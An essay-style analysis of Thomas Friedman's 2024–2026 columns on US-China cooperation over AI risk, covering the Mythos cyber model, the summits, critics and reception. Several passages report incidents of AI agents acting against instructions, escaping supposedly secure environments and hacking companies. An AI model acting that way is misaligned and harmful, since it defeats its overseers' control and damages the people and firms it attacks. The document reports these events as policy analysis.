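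The companies also have a conflict of interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI firms promoted the idea of a race with China. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Wang later went to Meta, one of the seven. The companies therefore shouldn't write the rules, but they still need to be involved, because nobody can control the release of a model without the company that built it.

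Something like Friedman's meeting did take place. Before the White House summit of September 2026, Hyams (2026) wrote in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that the heads of the biggest AI companies would join Trump and Xi there. Afterwards, Prescott (2026) complained in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that Washington, Beijing and the industry had all chosen ceremony over action.

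### What became of the April forecasts

Anthropic's prediction that other models would soon match Mythos came true almost at once. By early May, OpenAI also had a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company limited its distribution. Friedman expected Google to have one next, and then the Chinese companies.

The restraint in Friedman's April headline was temporary. Later in the year Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to do something like this, and Friedman quoted the statement, but he discussed only the possibilities that a few trusted companies would have the tool or that everyone would. Fable is a third possibility, in which anyone can use the model and the developer tries to block the dangerous uses. Anthropic did not need a treaty with China to do this. However, the arrangement depends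 on how well the safeguards work, and it does nothing about rival models with weaker safeguards or downloaded models whose users have removed them.

Friedman had more faith in government control. In May he called it "very wise" of Trump to consider overseeing models before their release. Conservatives were less pleased. The Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) pointed out that the administration had promised light regulation only a couple of months earlier, and that some officials now wanted the White House to treat AI like a drug awaiting approval.

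Later events support some of the complaint. The government imposed a ban and lifted it on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reported that by August there was a furious debate over whether Washington should review and license models. Critics said the "voluntary" review was voluntary in name only, because the government could retaliate against a company that stayed out and business customers might refuse any model that had not passed. They also objected that the review had no written standards and no appeal, and that an executive order required the benchmarking process to be classified.

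Secrecy makes some sense when the test is how well a model can break into a bank, but it is awkward for Friedman's plan because American officials can't ask Beijing to hold DeepSeek to a standard they won't show Anthropic. Mundie's first request was careful control of releases, and two countries can share that control only after the threshold is published.

By September the news was about attacks by AI systems themselves. Hyams describes a string of reports of AI agents that acted against instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Earlier that month a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In April Friedman had mentioned autonomous AIs as possible attackers, but his examples were all people (criminals, terrorists and children).

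### The September and November columns

Friedman returned to the subject twice before the White House summit. *Too late to stop the AI threat* (2026), as the Oman Observer headlined its reprint of 16 September, opens by describing the response to agents going rogue as "a festival of artificial intelligence policy incoherence". *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026) followed a week later and opens with Trump's prediction early in the Covid-19 pandemic that the virus would "miraculously" go away by April. The Argentine newspaper La Nación headlined this column more directly, as *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026) (controlling AI now matters more than the rivalry). It summarised the argument as a call for Trump and Xi to contain the risks together before a crisis forces them to act too late.

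These columns return to Friedman's 2025 fear of machines that choose to do harm. His evidence then was the server-room test, but a year later he could point to real incidents. They strengthen his claim that the danger is shared, because an agent that escapes from an American company could reach other countries. They also weaken the comparison with the Soviet Union, because the threat is now the technology itself, at times while its own makers are using it, rather than someone who has obtained it.

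His view of the AI companies also seems to have changed. In April he praised Anthropic's caution, and in May he wanted seven companies as partners. On 1 October El País of Uruguay printed what was apparently the "cry wolf" column under the title *Es hora de dar la voz de alarma sobre la IA* (2026). According to its summary, the big American and Chinese companies are not being candid about how little they understand the power and reach of their own models. The two positions are compatible, but the later one requires outside inspectors, which the I7 did not have.

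Friedman's timetable has also moved. In May he wrote that there was "no more road" down which to kick the problem. The same Uruguayan paper summarised his November column, *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (2026), as predicting that 2027 will be the year in which both countries fully understand AI as an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat. If so, two summits passed before either government understood the problem he had said in May could not wait. The prediction may describe 2026 accurately, but it gives the two governments another year after he had warned that later would be too late.

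### Is a shared danger enough?

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and they can often use them first. A company can run a model like Mythos over its own code before it sells the product, and fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. On this view, software will be safer after a difficult few years of patching. Mundie's plan for defensive tools depends on this being at least partly right. But some equipment never gets patched. Friedman notes that old systems, such as those of telecommunications companies, will be expensive to fix, and an attacker needs only one that the owner missed. Better defence therefore makes cooperation with China less urgent for a well-run bank, but it helps a small hospital with old machines much less.

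American chip policy is a more direct obstacle. The flyingpenguin post notes that Friedman proposed cooperation in the same week that Washington was restricting chip exports to China to hold back its AI. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* sets out the thinking behind such controls: competition with China matters above all else, artificial general intelligence is close, whoever reaches it first will probably win, and America's great advantage is its control over chips. It names Dario Amodei among the people who want to use that advantage to slow China down. Amodei heads Anthropic, the company whose restraint Friedman took as his warning.

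This limits what a deal can cover but doesn't rule one out. Western countries restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet Union throughout the arms talks of the 1970s. China could agree to help catch hackers while short of chips, because doing so would not affect the AI race. It would be much more suspicious of a limit on training powerful models, which would keep it behind America.

Each side may also see the talks as a chance to gain an advantage. Two days before Friedman's May column circulated, the Times published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), by Dean Ball and a co-author, who had guided AI policy under presidents of different parties. They were as alarmed as Friedman, but they described the United States as competing with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future and urged Washington to act. The same facts about Mythos can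 evidently be used to argue for cooperation with China or for competition.

The matter could look just as one-sided from Beijing. Every Glasswing member that Friedman names is American, so for a time American companies had early knowledge of flaws in software that China also uses. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined Xi's likely answer if Trump asked him to slow down: if you think your AI is spinning out of control, do something about it. That would be a reasonable reply to a proposal for a general slowdown, since the country in front has more to slow, but a poor one to a proposal about attackers, because Chinese power stations are as exposed to them as American ones.

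Harsanyi (2026), in *China is not our peer*, attacks the idea from the American side, calling it wishful or misguided to see China as an equal. Even if he is right, this matters little for the narrow proposal, because a country that isn't America's equal can still publish a model that lets strangers break into American hospitals.

Verification would still be a problem even with a common enemy. The newsletter Nonzero, which favours international safeguards, accepts that countries would have to be open enough to show they were complying. Both governments have a motive to keep these models away from terrorists, but they also have a motive to keep them for their own spies, and a promise not to do so would be almost impossible to check.

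The narrow proposal has one advantage over the adjudicator here, because breaches would be easy to detect. Suppose America and China agree that no company may publish a model for anyone to download if it can find flaws as well as Mythos. Any breach would be public, and foreign experts could download the model and test it the same day, so nobody would need to inspect a factory or a data centre. The agreement would not catch a secret sale to a criminal gang or the theft of a model from a company's servers, but it would block the easiest way for poor and unskilled attackers, the people Friedman is worried about, to get one. China would have to give up some of the appeal of its open models, and Friedman does not say what it should get in return.

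*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), published just after the September summit, implies a different kind of agreement. Governments own and aim missiles and can count them, so missile treaties limit their numbers. A pathogen can escape from a careful laboratory and harm the country that was studying it. Governments guard against pathogens by agreeing on laboratory safety standards and warning each other of outbreaks, and neither measure requires them to give up an arsenal. In May, Mundie compared AI to splitting the atom, but by September agents were breaking out and a column had begun with Covid, which made the pathogen the better comparison.

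Covid also shows that a government can have reasons to play down an outbreak, as Trump did, and a company whose agent has escaped would have the same reasons. Publishing the genome of a new virus mostly helps the people who make tests and vaccines, whereas publishing a new software flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. America and China could start by sharing information about escapes that have already happened and flaws they have already patched, which would cause them some embarrassment but wouldn't require them to give up any weapons.

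## Reception and influence

### One technology tutor

The most personal criticism of the AI columns concerns Friedman's relationship with Mundie, whom he calls his "technology tutor". Davi Ottenheimer, who has worked in security engineering for more than three decades, made this criticism on his blog, flyingpenguin, in an April 2026 post about the Mythos column. He argues that a student who cannot judge a subject can judge only how confident the tutor sounds.

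Much of the post is about Mundie's career. Alliant Computer Systems, which he co-founded, filed for bankruptcy in 1992, and at Microsoft he championed Windows CE, WebTV and interactive television, none of which lasted. These failures have little bearing on whether an AI model can find flaws in an operating system.

Ottenheimer also claims that the column "cites no other technical source" than Mundie, which is wrong as worded. The column, which the Australian site The Nightly reprinted as *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Anthropic's written statement at length and credits "technologists involved" with the news that companies had been talking privately to the Trump administration. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and the technologists told Friedman about those talks, so Mundie is the only named outsider who assesses the threat.

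Mundie may not have been entirely an outsider. In October 2024 Friedman told readers that Mundie "still advises" Microsoft, but in April 2026 he described him only as a former Microsoft director. Microsoft was then among the companies getting Mythos, and Mundie was recommending that only the most responsible companies get such models. If he was still advising Microsoft, as Planet Word's profile indicates, Friedman should have mentioned it again. Casey Newton's Platformer column on the same announcement, *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, opens with the disclosure that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the Microsoft tie changed Mundie's advice, but disclosing it would have let readers judge for themselves.

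The column lacked a second opinion, and the security expert Bruce Schneier gave one a month after the announcement. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, on Schneier on Security, he agreed that the announcement "contained an essential truth". But he added that Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable to Mythos, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. So Mundie had not misled Friedman about the danger, but the missing context matters more for the remedy. Mundie's first step was to control who gets the new models. If cheaper models can already do much of the same work, that step achieves less, and his second step, fixing the flaws quickly, becomes more urgent.

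Friedman has used other experts, including Manyika in 2023, and he has been open about how much he owes to Mundie. The deeper problem is that in his September 2025 column, Friedman describes Mundie as both a partner in forming the thesis and an expert worth quoting. Mundie can explain a thesis he helped to form, but quoting him adds no independent support for it. Melanie Mitchell, who has a stronger claim to authority on AI than Ottenheimer, objected that same month to Mundie's story about models learning to translate. Another computer scientist could have caught the problem before publication.

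### How far the columns travel

Friedman clearly has a large audience and good access to important people, but it is much harder to show that anyone in power has acted differently because of him.

Besides the reprints in Minnesota, Ireland, Argentina and Uruguay, The Nightly in Australia ran Friedman's September 2025 and April 2026 columns, and the Oman Observer ran his December 2024 call for cooperation with China. He has also made his case on CNBC, on the Times's Opinion podcast and in a long interview about China on The Ezra Klein Show, *Tom Friedman Thinks We're Getting China Dangerously Wrong*.

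Friedman's warnings about AI seem to have spread more widely than his proposal for the US and China to govern it together. The day after Anthropic's announcement, the newsletter NextDraft's *Restraint Constraint* led with his passage on the good and bad news about Mythos. A technology digest cited his private sources under the line *Anthropic's Mythos Preview is not a publicity stunt*. Neither extract concerns China. A political blog's recap of the Klein interview, *Tom Friedman Is Very Worried about America*, records his view that AI, climate change and disorder will dominate the coming decades, then moves on to robot factories, tariffs and a $7,800 Chinese electric car. It does not mention his proposal for joint governance. Three examples are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, since the idea of a child taking down the power grid is easier to retell than a plan for two countries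 to control AI.

### Access in Beijing

Friedman wrote that he spent a week in Beijing and Shanghai in December 2024 meeting officials, economists and entrepreneurs. The left-wing site Common Dreams quoted that passage while attacking him for clickbait. In March 2025 he gave his warning about soybeans and soy sauce to economists at the China Development Forum, an annual state-sponsored conference in Beijing.

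Mundie also has access to people who can get an idea to the Chinese government. On 28 February 2025 he and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, led the American side in a video meeting of a private US–Chinese expert dialogue on AI. The president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) led the Chinese side, which included a former ambassador to Washington, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council and a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu, according to CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025). The institute reports that the two sides agreed that AI governance was important and that they should keep talking, but it does not mention a shared architecture.

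Others had pursued US–China dialogue on AI before Friedman wrote about it. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 11 rounds by January 2025 (Brookings, 2025). Mundie's co-authors Schmidt and Kissinger met China's top leaders in July 2023. Schmidt later recalled in a Times essay, excerpted in New Savanna's *The Middle Kingdom Rising* (2025), that the leaders did not seem to fully grasp how powerful AI was. In July 2025, Schmidt expressed optimism at a conference in Shanghai about building trust "from the ground up", according to the Shanghai government's *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025). Friedman's column on a trust system came out five weeks later.

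Access of this kind also risks selection bias. Friedman reported Mundie's impression that Chinese experts worry more about AI than many Americans do. But people who agree to join a dialogue on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Chinese institutions choose which experts Americans meet.

### Who cites Friedman?

The clearest response to Friedman's columns has come from China. Xiao Qian, writing for the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings, built an article around the column of 25 March 2025, in which Friedman argued that cooperation on AI could do for stability now what Soviet–American arms control had done since the 1970s. In *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, Xiao (2025) agrees that cooperation is urgent and asks whether the two countries can find the trust it requires.

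Xiao's answer is quite different from Mundie's and includes no software referee. In Xiao's analysis, trust between states needs credibility, predictability and reliability, but mutual suspicion has destroyed credibility, Trump's early foreign policy made predictability scarce, and AI systems themselves are unreliable. Xiao wants each country to define the sensitive areas where it will not cooperate, to stop enlarging them, and to start with exchanges on safety principles and best practices. Xiao's centre had already been discussing AI risk with Americans for more than five years, so Friedman is unlikely to have introduced it to the idea, but he did give Xiao a famous American to quote.

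Few Washington policymakers or AI company leaders seem to have cited the columns. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate AI guardrails with Xi, including technological verification. They gave safety incidents as their reason, and the passages quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* do not mention Friedman. Other legislators doubted that cooperation was wise. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor around the time of the Beijing summit that he was unsure China was a trustworthy partner and expected an AI channel to involve theft of intellectual property.

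Official opinion has moved little toward Friedman's view. In June 2026, a month after the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the AI diplomacy with Beijing, said that the biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Friedman has argued nearly the opposite since December 2024. Bessent evidently thinks he can negotiate with China while still treating it as the main danger.

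### What the two governments agreed

The US and Chinese governments were discussing AI before Friedman called on them to do so. At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should discuss the risks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). According to Xiao, the two sides had different priorities, with China objecting to American trade restrictions and the Americans raising China's misuse of AI.

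The US and China took more than a year to negotiate their November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, writes that it took so long because Beijing is inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to separate itself from Russia to agree. Friedman first called for joint rules a month after the statement, so he was following the diplomats, although he wanted far more than they had achieved.

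The talks then stopped for about two years. In April 2026 Friedman asked that AI be a top subject at the Beijing summit, and in May it was on the agenda. According to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, and Bessent named the coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the meeting's three most important achievements. This is the closest match between one of Friedman's requests and an official act, although the two countries agreed only to talk, and he had wanted them to keep dangerous models away from criminals.

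In September the United States and China named their talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and added a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Friedman wanted action before a crisis, but the channel is mostly useful once one has started.

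Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same piece notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After Shenzhen, however, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

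None of this resembles the September 2025 plan, which called for three working groups and an adjudicator in every device. The governments have started exchanging testing practices and talking regularly, which is much closer to Xiao's modest list. Their official statements also differ from the plan by emphasizing human control. The nuclear statement was about human control, Bessent wants "human judgment firmly in command", and Xi said at the September summit that AI must always stay under human control. This is the idea the governments have agreed on most readily, but Mundie, who thinks only AI can regulate AI, considers it inadequate.

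### The other advocates

Sullivan's essay appeared in January 2026, three months before Mythos, and contained much of the common-foe argument. He wrote that terrorists could threaten both countries by using AI to paralyse infrastructure or make new bioweapons. He also explained carefully why arms control is only a partial model for AI. He made the points about private companies and dual use that Friedman had made earlier, and added that algorithms are harder to count than warheads and that nobody knows how far the technology will go. Sullivan is more useful on procedure because he has negotiated with Beijing, and he asks for regular meetings of senior officials rather than a new architecture. He also worked to keep America ahead, which he does not see as contradicting cooperation with China.

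Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote about AI and China in the Times a week after Friedman's Mythos column. He argued that Chinese firms were getting around American chip controls and that Washington should work with Beijing, according to Financial Radars' summary, *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026). He had formed his impressions on a trip through four Chinese cities in March, before the Mythos announcement, so Friedman's column is unlikely to have given him the idea.

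Mallaby's proposal is also more complete. In a June interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he separates the risk of war between the superpowers from the risk that criminals, terrorists and rogue states obtain the technology. In the nuclear age, deterrence contained the first risk, and a non-proliferation treaty with inspections dealt with the spread of weapons. He thinks China will soon have a model like Mythos and, if it continues its current practice, will release it for anyone to download. A developer cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were able to cut off attackers who had used their models in a cyberattack in Mexico.

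Mallaby therefore wants America and China to restrict such releases together, and he would loosen some chip controls to get China's agreement. Friedman did not say what China would receive in return, and this is a plausible concession. It could be too large, since better chips would also help China's military, but it gives the two countries something to bargain over. Mallaby would also give other governments with responsible AI safety institutes their own switches for the models their companies depend on, so that Washington could not cut them off on a whim.

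Robert Wright argues in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* (July 2026) that narrow deals between hostile powers will not be enough and that safety requires deep economic, cultural and scientific ties. Such ties would let each country observe the other informally, in addition to any formal inspections. His view is closer to Friedman's position in 2025 than to his narrower one in 2026.

Wright's best evidence that opinion is moving comes from Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst and China hawk who said that month that a treaty with China would have to be "on the table". Harris was reacting to Washington's decision to hold back two American models while it assessed them. If such caution becomes routine, he reasoned, China could use the time to catch up, so America must either sign a verifiable treaty or sabotage Chinese AI by means short of open war. This reasoning could lead a hawk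 to support cooperation, and it does not depend on trusting China or on anything in Friedman's columns.

More writers took similar positions that autumn. In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accepted that neither country was ready to slow down but thought they had plenty to discuss. On 1 October, Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, published *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (Raimondo, 2026). Her headline is a fair definition of Friedman's "co-opetition". Sullivan had recommended the same approach in January, and Brookings had advised roughly the same during Trump's first term.

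### Did Friedman lead, spread or follow?

Friedman's influence varies by idea. He and Mundie took the lead in proposing an adjudicator, but no government has followed them. On official talks about AI, he was more than a year behind the diplomats. He was early to raise cyberattacks, and five weeks before the Beijing summit he brought the request for its agenda to a very large readership.

That timing makes some influence possible, but other explanations for AI's place on the agenda are stronger. Carnegie Endowment (2026), which welcomed its inclusion, pointed to the flaws that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had uncovered and to Bessent's warning that AI could be used to attack American banks at scale. Officials also got the news earlier than Friedman's readers and from better sources, because the companies had been talking to them privately.

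The September agreements also had many possible causes other than Friedman's columns, and the two leaders would have had ample reason to set up a hotline even if he had written nothing that month. The rogue agents and the resignation at Anthropic were already public. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI's Sam Altman had followed, while OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments could share information about threats.

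Friedman's most plausible contribution is that he helped make US–China cooperation on AI a respectable opinion during the two years when the governments were not talking to each other about it. He argued for cooperation in late 2024 and throughout 2025, when Washington mostly discussed China as a rival to beat. An official persuaded by his columns would have no reason to say so, so the shortage of citations is only weak evidence that they lacked influence.

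Mallaby's experience is better evidence, because it concerns whether officials had absorbed the argument, whether from Friedman or someone else. In June 2026, after the Mythos column, the common-foe column and the Beijing summit, he met a senior Trump administration official. He came away with the sense that there was "zero thinking" about the spread of dangerous models to criminals and terrorists, the danger Friedman had put at the centre of both columns. That impression came from a meeting with one official, however, and Bessent at least had been worrying about the banks.
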